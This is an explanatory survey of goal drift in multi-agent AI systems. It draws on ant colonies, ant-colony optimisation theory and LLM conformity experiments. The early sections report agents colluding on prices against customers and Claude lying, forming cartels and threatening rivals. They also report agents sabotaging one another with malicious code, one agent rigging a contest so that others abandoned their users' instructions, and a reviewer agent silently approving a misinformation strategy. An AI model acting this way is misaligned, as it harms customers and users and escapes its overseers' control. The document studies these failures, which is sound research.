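In a pricing game, agents coordinated well, but against customers' interests. Three to eight agents sold the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such a game, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round three. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched prices to the penny using a public board of listings, which served the same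 purpose as a scent trail.

Anthropic describes both cases as collusion. The evidence is stronger for the private channel, where the agents discussed what they were doing. Matching prices alone could also result from competition, which would push every seller towards the same low price, and Anthropic does not give the matching price. Whether this counts as drift depends on whose goal is meant. The agents followed their prompts, but anyone who had set up the market to get low prices would have been disappointed.

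Training can make such behaviour more or less likely. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites a business competition between agents in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

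### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents cannot all succeed. Three copies of one model worked on a shared server, each with orders to convert the same Python program into a different language. None knew about the others at the start. The researchers ran the test 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended.

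Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. That figure overstates how gentle Mythos 5 was, because in some runs its agents locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action faster.

In many cases, agents that reached a truce cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. In several runs with Mythos 5, however, they settled the conflict themselves with a contest to see which language performed best. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions, though none of the users had agreed to settle the matter that way.

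A difference reward could not have solved this problem, because the three orders did not define a G. Someone would first have had to decide which language the program should be in, or at least how to choose it. The agents could find out that their orders conflicted, but they could not tell from the orders which one should take priority.

### Groups with assigned roles

A group can also lose part of its goal when it divides up the work. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with groups on 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. In ten, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal, in scenarios based on real cases brought by US regulators. In the other two, a software team built a system to recommend news or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The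 consultancy's ethics score measured how closely it followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The software team's score measured how much misinformation its system recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

Shen and colleagues studied groups with assigned roles, not swarms, so their findings are only indirect evidence about swarms. The roles included manager, cost analyst and web-search intern, and in the software team a project manager divided and assigned the work. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 variations of the consultancy, including flat and random structures, and found that the structure made little difference to the gap between groups and single agents. But even in the flat groups, the agents had assigned roles.

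With Claude Opus 4.1, groups did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters who did not know whether a proposal came from a group or a single agent gave group proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and single-agent proposals 0.72. Single agents refused tasks more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated scores.

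The agents' messages suggest how the groups came to overlook ethics. Agents with a broad role often raised concerns, while those with a narrow task, such as financial projections, did their work without considering whether the plan was harmful. When an agent objected or refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued with those who were willing. Being able to work without a silent member makes a group resilient, but here it also let the group proceed without the agent that had noticed the problem.

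Reviewers did not reliably catch problems either. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows the group's ethics score minus the single agent's, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

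| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the scores of groups and single agents equally, so groups remained just as far behind. Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models in the study mostly showed none. GPT-4.1's single agents also scored poorly on ethics, so the lack of a gap doesn't mean its groups behaved well. GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the instructions for working in a group, such as the format for sending emails, so its results are weak evidence of how a functioning group would behave.

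## How feedback turns chance into a fixed habit

A swarm can also settle on the wrong behavior even when every member works properly and the reward is sound, because positive feedback strengthens whatever the group happened to do first.

### Two equal branches

*Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999) describes the simplest demonstration, in which Jean-Louis Deneubourg's team put a bridge with two equally long branches between a colony of Argentine ants and its food. In a typical trial, traffic shifted between the branches at first, but within half an hour most of the ants were using the upper one. Nothing favoured the upper branch, so the ants could just as easily settle on the lower one in the next trial.

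In the choice formula from the unequal bridge, with k = 20 and n = 2, the first ants choose almost as if tossing a fair coin, and ten tosses split unevenly about three times in four. If six ants take one branch and four take the other, the next ant takes the leading branch with probability 0.54. That probability rises to 0.64 at 60 to 40 and to 0.86 at 150 to 50. The early lead is random drift, a change caused by chance alone, and the ants' response to the scent then makes it permanent.

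This costs the colony nothing, because the branches are equally good. It becomes expensive when a better option turns up later.

### A shortcut that opens too late

In 18 experiments that Bonabeau and colleagues report, the ants had only a long branch for the first 30 minutes. When the researchers then opened a second branch half as long, the colonies kept using the long one. In experiments where both branches were open from the start, most colonies chose the short one. The ants followed the same rule in both cases, and the only difference was when the short branch opened.

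If 200 ants have crossed the long branch before the short one opens, the formula gives the next ant a less than 1% probability of trying the short branch. The few that try it leave too little scent to attract others, while hundreds more renew the old trail. This is lock-in, a state that feedback holds in place even when a better one is available. Chance played little part here, since the long branch was at first the only way to the food.

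Another species, the black garden ant *Lasius niger*, escapes the trap. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997) explain that an ant halfway along the long branch often notices that it is walking almost at right angles to the direction it needs to go, and turns back. In laboratory experiments by Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992), colonies of this species reliably chose the shorter path, and these U-turns contributed much more to the choice than scent laid in both directions. The ants still follow trails, but each can check them against its own memory of where the nest or food is.

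### Ant mills

*Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History* (Delsuc, 2003) describes how a disturbance can separate a group of foraging army ants from the main column of a raid. The lost ants follow one another, and if the front of the line meets its own trail, the line closes into a circle known as an ant mill. The ants keep adding scent to the circle, which makes it harder to leave, and they may walk until they die of exhaustion. The naturalist William Beebe, who gave the first description in 1921, saw a mill 370 metres around that took each ant two and a half hours to complete.

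*A unique case of circular milling in ants* (Schneirla, 1944) analyses a mill that formed outdoors in Panama and compares it with an earlier laboratory case and with circling in caterpillars and fish. Other researchers have since produced mills in simulated colonies, so trail-following can apparently cause mills without disease or injury.

The rule that kills these ants normally helps them, because an ant that follows the trail during a raid stays in contact with the colony. In a mill the trail is just as strong and the ant ahead is still moving, so an ant cannot sense from its immediate surroundings that it is walking in a circle. Natural selection has not removed the habit, possibly because groups rarely get cut off and following the trail is useful the rest of the time.

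### Why trail values wander

Computer scientists have worked out how quickly chance can take over in search algorithms, where they call the effect "genetic drift". Consider a problem with n yes-or-no choices. For each choice, the algorithm stores a trail value p, the probability that an ant picks "yes", which starts at 0.5. In a simple ant algorithm that Sudholt and Witt (2016), in *Update Strength in EDAs and ACO*, analysed, two ants each build a complete answer in every round. The program then reinforces the better answer:

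p ← (1 − e) × p + e, if the better answer has "yes" for this choice

p ← (1 − e) × p, if it has "no"

Here e is the evaporation rate. It also sets the strength of the update, because the program adds as much scent as it can remove.

Some choices have no effect on which answer wins. For such a choice, the winner has "yes" with probability p, purely by chance. The trail value therefore rises by e × (1 − p) with probability p and falls by e × p with probability 1 − p. These changes cancel out on average, but p still wanders from 0.5 until it comes close to 0 or 1. It tends to stay there because almost all the ants now make the same choice and hardly any leave scent for the other.

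Stronger updates speed this up for the following reasons:

1. Starting from 0.5, one round moves p up or down by e/2.
2. The random steps partly cancel, so after t rounds p is typically about (e/2) × √t from where it began.
3. To reach 0.25 or 0.75, p has to move 0.25, which takes roughly 1/(4e²) rounds.

That is about 25 rounds when e is 0.1 and about 2,500 when e is 0.01, so making the update ten times weaker delays random drift a hundredfold. Doerr and Zheng (2019) proved in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs* that the expected time does grow in proportion to 1/e². If the program averages the best u answers in each round instead of using only one, the time is proportional to u/e², so averaging ten answers makes drift ten times slower.

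Most choices do affect the score, so both the score and chance move p. Suppose the score is simply the number of "yes" choices, a standard test called OneMax. Any one choice decides the winner only when the two answers are otherwise almost tied, which at first happens in a share of rounds proportional to 1/√n. In those rounds p rises by e/4 on average. The score's influence therefore takes on the order of √n/e rounds to move p by 0.25, while chance takes on the order of 1/e² rounds. The score's influence is faster if e is well below 1/√n.

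The safe limit is lower still, because among n trail values a few will wander much faster than is typical. Sudholt and Witt's analysis puts it at

e ≤ 1/(c × √n × log n)

where c is a constant that has to be large enough. For 10,000 choices, even c = 1 would give an e of only about 0.001. That is far below the 0.5 that worked well for the travelling salesman problem, but that program combined the trails of many ants and also used the distances between cities.

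Below the limit, the search takes on the order of √n/e rounds, so weaker updates make it slower. At the limit, it takes about n × log n rounds. Stronger updates don't make the search any faster on this problem, because some trail values reach the wrong extreme and correcting them takes at least on the order of n × log n rounds. If e is larger than roughly 1/log n, the algorithm behaves chaotically and its running time grows exponentially with n.

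These limits depend on the problem. In a test called Needle, one answer scores well and all the others score the same, so the ants get no information until they happen to find the good one. According to *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2018), the update strength would have to shrink in proportion to 2^(−n), where n is the number of choices, to avoid random drift on this problem. For 30 choices, 2^(−n) is about one billionth. *A Runtime Analysis of the Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm on Generalized LeadingOnes* (2025) extended this kind of analysis to choices with more than two options, which are closer to an ant's choice among several cities.

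### Problems that mislead the search

Unlike Needle, which gives no guidance, some problems give misleading guidance. DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, for example, groups the choices into pairs and scores the pairs in order. Each "yes, yes" pair earns two points, up to the first pair that is anything else. That pair earns one point if it is "no, no" and none if it is mixed, and later pairs do not count.

The score misleads the search because "no, no" beats a mixed pair, although "yes, yes" is better than both. Random drift makes this worse, because the later pairs don't affect the score until all the earlier ones are right, and until then their trail values change at random. By the time a pair affects the score, both of its values may be close to "no", and the ants then score better by leaving them there.

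*From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) describes how this affects an algorithm that builds a batch of answers in each round and sets its trail values to match the best of them. If the batches are small compared with n, the expected search time grows at least exponentially with the batch size. If each batch has at least on the order of n × log n answers, the algorithm almost always succeeds in little more than n/2 rounds. Larger batches than necessary waste time, because each answer takes time to evaluate.

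Most researchers therefore advise avoiding random drift, although *Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (2023) notes that nobody has proved it is always a problem. Zheng and Doerr knew of no case in which allowing strong drift gave an algorithm of this kind a clear advantage as problems grow. Florescu, Kaufmann and colleagues described one in *Faster Optimization Through Genetic Drift* (2024). Their problem ranks the choices in a new random order of importance each round. When two answers are compared, the winner is the one with "yes" at the most important choice where they differ, so only one choice per round receives useful information.

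With so little information, the algorithm can avoid random drift only by making updates weaker than about 1/n, and the search then takes more than about n² rounds. With much stronger updates, many trail values go to the wrong extreme, but the algorithm corrects them quickly enough to finish in a time only slightly more than proportional to n. Strong updates work here because "yes" is the better option for each choice taken alone, so the ants can correct mistakes one at a time. On DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, they would have to change both choices in a pair at once. Florescu and colleagues do not claim that strong updates are better in general.

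### When a particle swarm stops too early

A mediocre answer can take over a population and stop further exploration, which Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella call premature convergence, or stagnation. Particle swarms can stagnate too, though they have no trails. Once the particles and the best points that attract them are all in one place, the pull almost disappears, and the particles keep moving only because of their remaining speed, which shrinks at every step.

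The swarm then stops whether or not it has found a good point. It may not even have found the best point nearby, because the particles respond to the distances between points and not to how good the scores are. The swarm takes longer to stop if particles share information only with their neighbors in a ring.

### What the remedies cost

Bonabeau and colleagues note that faster evaporation can let an artificial colony switch to a short branch that opens late. Suppose ten ants cross the long branch each minute and half of the scent evaporates in the same time. The trail then levels off at the scent left by 20 ants, however long the colony uses it. Under the choice formula, a new branch now attracts 20% of the ants instead of less than 1%. But with the same numbers, the colony would also struggle to settle on one of two equal branches, because traffic would return to an even split after any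 chance lead.

Evaporation can also erase a good option before any ant has tried it. Suppose the chance that an ant takes a certain link is 1% in the first round and falls by a tenth after each round in which none does. The chances over all rounds add up to only 10%, so the probability that no ant ever uses the link is at least 90%. Manthey, van Rhijn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Convergence and Running Time of Time-dependent Ant Colony Algorithms* that an algorithm with constant evaporation and no lower limit on trail strength can therefore never find the best answer in some runs. Ants wandering at random would be certain to find it eventually.

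One solution is to slow evaporation as the search goes on. Manthey and colleagues proved that an ant algorithm is certain to find the best answer eventually if the evaporation rate in round m is a/m, where a is less than 1/(2L) and L is the largest number of steps the best route could have. But this can take a very long time. If L is 10, a must be below 0.05, and even at 0.05 an unused trail takes around 10^20 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original strength. For a related algorithm that looks for shortest paths, they showed that slowing evaporation can make the search time grow faster than any fixed power of the number of places on the map.

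Setting a lower limit on each trail, as in MAX–MIN Ant System, takes less time because evaporation can continue at full speed. Manthey and colleagues analysed this idea mathematically on the same shortest-path problem, with a limit that falls in proportion to 1/log m. For a fixed evaporation rate and n places, the expected search time grows no faster than n⁴ × log n, which is manageable but still slow compared with ordinary shortest-path methods. In the end, scent remains only on shortest paths.

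Fixed limits on the trail values make the ants keep exploring after they have nothing left to learn. In the yes-or-no problems, the values are usually kept between 1/n and 1 − 1/n. Even when every value has reached the correct limit, an ant makes all n choices correctly only about 37% of the time. A value stuck at the wrong limit also recovers slowly, because on average an ant tries the neglected option in only one of every n answers.

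Another remedy is to erase the trails and start again. Zheng and Doerr did this with the compact genetic algorithm, which changes its probabilities in steps of 1/K, so a larger K means weaker updates. Their program starts with K = 2 and stops after 4K² rounds, before random drift is likely to do much damage. It then doubles K and restarts with fresh probabilities, so the runs last 16, 64, 256 rounds and so on. Together, the discarded runs add only about a third to the length of the longest one, but each restart loses whatever the swarm had learned.

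In experiments on four standard problems, restarting was somewhat slower than using the best fixed K, but it avoided the very poor results that small values of K can give, and the user does not need to know the best K in advance. Zheng and Doerr chose restarts because they saw no clear way to repair the probabilities after random drift had distorted them, or to tell during a run whether a change came from information or luck. But a restart needs a shared clock and something that can reset every trail at once, which an ant colony lacks.

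### Stories passed down a chain

Language models can change a message in a consistent direction as they pass it on. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, using a method from research on human culture. One agent receives a text, writes its own version and passes that on to the next agent, which does the same. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were along each chain. They also varied the starting text, the instructions, the model and its size.

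The texts moved towards particular end states, which Perez and colleagues call attractors. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. Testing a single retelling could easily miss such an effect. If a model moves the length of every text a fifth of the way towards 100 words, one retelling shortens a 300-word text only to 260 words, which might look like ordinary editing. After ten retellings, that text has about 121 words, and one that started with 20 words has about 91. Most of the difference in length is gone, although no single agent changed either text very much.

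Running a group several times can help designers tell random drift from an attractor. On the bridge with equal branches, repeated trials can end on different sides because the outcome depends on chance. Chains with an attractor end up in similar places even from different starting points, because every agent has the same slight bias. Averaging over many chains would remove the effects of chance but leave the shared bias, much as averaging the answers of copies of one model leaves their shared error.

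These experiments used models from 2024, and newer models may have different attractors. A chain is also simpler than a swarm, where an agent may receive several versions of a message and compare them. But agents that repeatedly rewrite a shared summary work much like a chain, since each version starts from the last. If they keep the original text and check the summary against it from time to time, they may be able to notice how far it has moved, as a black garden ant notices that a well-marked trail is taking it the wrong way.

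## How a group settles against its members' own leaning

In many groups, an agent sees what several others have chosen, and language models tend to pick the option that looks more popular. This conformity can lead a group to settle on an option that its members would be less likely to choose alone. Researchers have mostly compared the group's choice with the models' own leaning, in tests where no designer had asked for either option. Their results therefore show how a group could drift from its intended goal, but not how often this happens.

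### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language-model agents play the naming game, which researchers had already used to study how people come to share a word. A typical group had 24 copies of one model. Each game goes as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a letter from a list of ten, without seeing the other's choice. The program shuffles the list every time.
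3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent stores both choices and the result in its memory, which holds its last five games.

The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points and does not mention a wider group. Each agent knows only what happened in its own recent games, so the set-up fits the definition of a swarm better than most experiments with language models.

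At first, most pairs of agents chose different letters, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter spread until every agent used it. With three of the four models, this happened by round 15, where a round has as many games as the group has agents. Groups of 200 also agreed on a letter, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups systematically settled on A, which single agents already strongly preferred. But when the only choices were Q and M, groups of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M, even though agents with empty memories had chosen it in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. Groups running the other three models also developed a preference that their members had not shown at the start.

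### A leaning that an empty memory hides

The preference came from how agents responded to their history. After one game, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, whichever letter it was. By the third game, it no longer treated the two letters alike. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time, when equal treatment would also have given 84.8%. Across the likely histories, agents chose M in 56.3% of third games. Each extra M then appeared in another agent's memory and made M more likely to match next time.

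So the agents were unbiased only in the sense that they had no preference before playing. An engineer could have found the bias in a single agent by giving it invented histories. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* uses this method. An agent that remembers up to five games, played with two words, has 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one. For each memory, the researchers obtained the probability that the model would choose each word. They then used these probabilities to simulate whole groups without running the model again.

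Simulating groups from stored probabilities instead of querying live agents seems sound. An early version of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memory states. The two differed significantly in four states, about as many as chance would produce, and groups of live agents gave results close to the simulated ones.

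The simulations used only measurements of single agents, so Quadir went too far in writing, in a City St George's, University of London article about the study, that no amount of single-agent evaluation would reveal outcomes of this kind. But those measurements covered every possible history, and the researchers still had to simulate the agents' meetings to learn what a group would settle on.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

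The simulations covered four models, eleven pairs of words with social meaning and groups of two to a million agents. Interaction between agents could amplify, create or reverse a leaning. Llama 3.1 agents already preferred "Mexican" to "American", and groups of 24 settled on it more often than single agents chose it. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them favoured "African". Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

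Agents started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his" whichever of the four models they ran, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

In every case, larger groups were more likely to settle on the favoured word. The figures for GPT-4o with "White" and "African" are typical of the pattern:

| Number of agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
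|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

In a group of three, one or two lucky matches can decide the outcome. In a group of 1,000, hundreds of pairs play before any one word can spread far, so the luck mostly cancels out. The bias in how agents respond to their histories does not cancel, because every agent has it. As a group grows, random drift therefore matters less and the shared bias has more influence on the outcome.

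The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A test at one size can therefore mislead. For example, a test of the "straight" and "gay" pair with five Llama agents would have shown no reversal. Even large Llama groups often failed to agree on "old" or "young" and on "less" or "more".

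Even when one outcome is certain, another can also be stable. The researchers calculated that in an infinitely large group, for most combinations of model and words, either only the favoured word was stable or both words were. When both are stable, a large group that starts with empty memories always reaches the favoured word, but a group that already agrees on the other word can stay with it. This is the same kind of lock-in that kept the ants on the long branch.

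Real agents would usually exchange more than one word. When the researchers let agents add a short justification for each choice, groups still developed preferences that single agents lacked, and these preferences were still stronger in larger groups. The researchers have not yet established how often reversals occur when agents give justifications.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

In the naming game, agents earn points for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed that incentive in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) to see whether agents would agree anyway.

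Half of the agents start with one opinion and half with the other. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and their current opinions, and asks it to choose which opinion to support. The agent has no memory, does not see its own current opinion and is not told to agree with the others. The opinions are letters, such as k and z, and the program keeps swapping their names at random to cancel any bias toward one letter. Swapping did not work for "yes" and "no", because the models' bias toward "yes" was too strong.

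With 50 agents, groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs. Groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. To describe the difference, let

m = (A − B) / N

where A and B are the numbers of agents holding each opinion and N is the size of the group. A value of 1 means that everyone supports A, −1 that everyone supports B, and 0 an even split. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent picks A was close to

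P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when its input is 0. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, sets how strongly an agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. Physicists use the same formula for the atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with one another.

A lasting majority can form when β is above 1, but full agreement requires more. When everyone supports A, an agent still picks B with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents then has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and this falls below one when

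β > ½ ln N

The threshold rises from about 2.0 for 50 agents to 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β fell as groups grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

The figure of 1,000 agents needs some care because GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement at that size comes from a single run. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that the set-up was deliberately minimal, with no memory, no stakes and no correct answer, and that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". He said it would be a mistake to take the results as evidence that agents can already collaborate on complex tasks.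 ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* adds that comparisons with human groups need caution, because people coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals, while these agents saw only a list of choices.

### Adding a leaning to the formula

Swapping the letters removed the agents' preferences, but the options in most real choices are not interchangeable. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the letters with 100 pairs of meaningful opinions. Most were political or social, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and six were neutral, such as "cats" and "dogs". It tested nine models, mainly in groups of 50 copies of the same model. As before, each agent saw everyone else's opinion and had no memory.

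Almost all the combinations of model and opinion pair fitted a formula with one extra term:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here h is the agent's leaning, which is positive if the model leans toward A and negative if it leans toward B. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent picks A with probability 0.60. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, m is −0.8 and the probability falls to 0.06, although the agent's leaning has not changed.

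Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, they consistently settled on "gender self-identification". When 35 of them started with "biological sex classification", some runs ended on that term and some on the other. When 45 did, virtually all the runs ended on "biological sex classification". Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups running the same model settled on "renewable energy" from every starting point. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B also returned to that model's leaning every time, even on the gender pair.

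De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the side opposite to its members' leaning. This does not mean the group's answer is wrong, and many of the pairs concern contested political questions. The researchers estimated each leaning from agents that could see a group's opinions, so h may differ from what the same model would answer alone.

### How strong a leaning has to be

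The formula predicts when a group can get stuck on the option its members lean against. Suppose the agents lean towards A, so h is positive, and that the group is large enough for the effects of chance to be negligible.

1. Count support for A as 1 and support for B as −1. The average opinion of agents that have just updated is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)].
2. The group stops changing when this average equals the current value of m, so m = tanh[β(m + h)].
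3. On a graph, the left side of this equation is a straight line and the right side an S-shaped curve. If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak, they cross three times. Two crossings are stable, one with most agents on A and one with most on B. The third is a watershed between them. A stronger leaning shifts the curve until the stable point on the B side meets the watershed and both disappear.
4. At that moment the curve just touches the line, so the two have the same slope. The line has a slope of 1 and the curve a slope of β(1 − m²). Therefore m² = 1 − 1/β, and on the B side m = −s, where s = √(1 − 1/β).
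5. Putting m = −s into the equation in step 2 gives the limit on the leaning:

h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If h is below h_c, a group that starts far enough on the B side stays there. If h is above h_c, the group returns to A from any starting point.

For β = 2, s is about 0.707 and artanh(s) about 0.881, so h_c is about 0.27. The table shows two groups that start with 95% of their agents on B. For simplicity, all the agents update at once in each round.

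| Value of m after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| h = 0.4 | −0.90 | −0.76 | −0.62 | −0.41 | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The group with h = 0.1 stays with B, the opinion its members lean against, and about 48 of every 50 agents support it. The group with h = 0.4 moves away from B, slowly at first and then quickly as the majority for B disappears.

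Even the first group normally gets stuck on B only if more than 60% of its agents support B at the start, which puts it past its watershed at m = −0.20. From an even split, it would normally settle on A. In the experiments, the researchers created the wrong majority by choosing the agents' starting opinions. In practice, such a majority might form because one option was available earlier, or because someone planted it.

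The limit rises with conformity, from about 0.14 at β = 1.5 to 0.43 at β = 3, so a leaning of 0.4 is enough to free a group at β = 2 but not at β = 3. De Marzo and colleagues found that the larger model in each of three families tended to follow the majority more closely, although the difference was pronounced in only one family. Groups of more capable models could therefore be more easily trapped in a choice their members lean against, unless those leanings are also stronger.

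### How many opinion pairs can trap a group

In the main text of their study, the researchers give the share of opinion pairs in the trapping region, where h is below the limit, for three of the nine models:

| Model | Share of pairs in the trapping region |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | more than 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 60% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini) | about 30% |

Smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had a weaker majority force and fewer pairs in the region. To test the prediction, the researchers picked 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten groups on each pair, starting with 95% of the agents on the wrong side. The limit correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed on the wrong side from those where groups recovered.

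The shares apply to one way of asking the question. Five versions of the prompt all gave the same S-shaped curve, but they shifted β and h enough to move some pairs into or out of the trapping region. Changing how randomly the models chose their words made little difference. The agents also had little chance to think, because the researchers turned off or minimized extended reasoning in the models that had it and gave the agents opinions without any arguments for them.

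Larger groups might be easier to trap. In tests of three models with 20 to 500 agents, β stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while leanings tended to weaken. But in the 1,000-agent study, β fell as groups grew for most models. The two studies used different models and different kinds of opinion, so it is unclear which pattern is more general.

### Stubborn agents that leave again

A minority of members that never change their position can create a majority that lasts after they leave. De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that supported "gender self-identification" and added 35 stubborn agents that always supported the other opinion. The regular agents switched, and they did not switch back when the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, where the leaning was stronger, the group returned to its original opinion after the stubborn agents left, even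 when there had been 225 of them.

The 35 stubborn agents were fewer than the 50 regular ones, but they reduced m from close to 1 to about (50 − 35)/85, or 0.18. If β is 2 and h is 0.1, a regular agent then picks B about a quarter of the time. Each agent that does so reduces the majority for A, which makes the next agent more likely to pick B.

To find the tipping point, let z be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of regular ones, and let m now include both kinds. If the stubborn agents support B, the group settles where

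m = tanh[β(m + h)] − z(1 + m)

For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the stable point on the A side disappears when z reaches about 0.28, so fifteen stubborn agents are enough to move 50 regular ones away from A. Bringing the group back would take only about six stubborn agents favoring A, because the regular agents already lean toward it.

De Marzo and colleagues measured the tipping points by gradually shifting from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other, and then back again. The measured points were close to the predicted ones. With the same number of stubborn agents, a group could hold either opinion, depending on which side the stubborn agents had started on. The agents had no memory, so the group's past was recorded only in their current opinions, much as an ant colony's earlier traffic is recorded only in the scent on the ground.

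The researchers report that fewer than 10% of agents were enough to tip a group in some cases, but in their main demonstration, 35 stubborn agents made up 41% of everyone the regular agents could see. However, an agent responds to the opinions it sees and cannot tell how many members are behind them, so a few members that post often or under several names could have the effect of a much larger number.

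In the naming game, the number of stubborn agents needed to overturn an agreed letter varied even more widely. Flint Ashery and colleagues found tipping points from 2% of the group, or one agent in 48, to 67%, a majority. It took more stubborn agents to shift a group from its favoured letter than from the other one. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any stubborn agents. A similar experiment with people had found a tipping point of about 25%.

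### Agents that see only their neighbours

In both studies of majority-following, every agent saw the opinions of the whole group. Members of a swarm have only local information, so conformity may matter less among them. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, put agents on a square grid where each saw only its four nearest neighbours. The prompt listed the neighbours' states, each "yes" or "no", and asked which state the agent would like to have. The groups often came close to full agreement on "yes", but mainly because the agents already preferred "yes".

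De Nobili separated the two influences with the formula

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = 2(H + Jk)

where H is the pull of the agent's own preference and J the pull of each neighbour. The number k is the count of neighbours with "yes" minus the count with "no", so it ranges from −4 to 4. In all three models, H was much larger than J. Llama 3.1 8B showed the strongest conformity, with J about 0.35 and H about 2.8 when its word choice was least random. On those figures, an agent whose four neighbours all have "no" still picks "yes" about 94% of the time.

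Converting these figures into the terms of the earlier formula gives a β of about 1.4 and a leaning h of about 2. The limit for that β is only 0.11, so the group would be nowhere near the trapping region. (The limit assumes that agents see the whole group, so it applies only roughly to a grid.)

The experiment does not show that local information protects a group, because De Nobili changed more than what the agents could see. He also used three small models and the labels "yes" and "no", for which models have an unusually strong preference. A fairer test would give the same model the same opinions, once with four neighbours in view and once with the whole group. Agents in the naming game also had only local information, but some groups still reversed their members' initial leaning.

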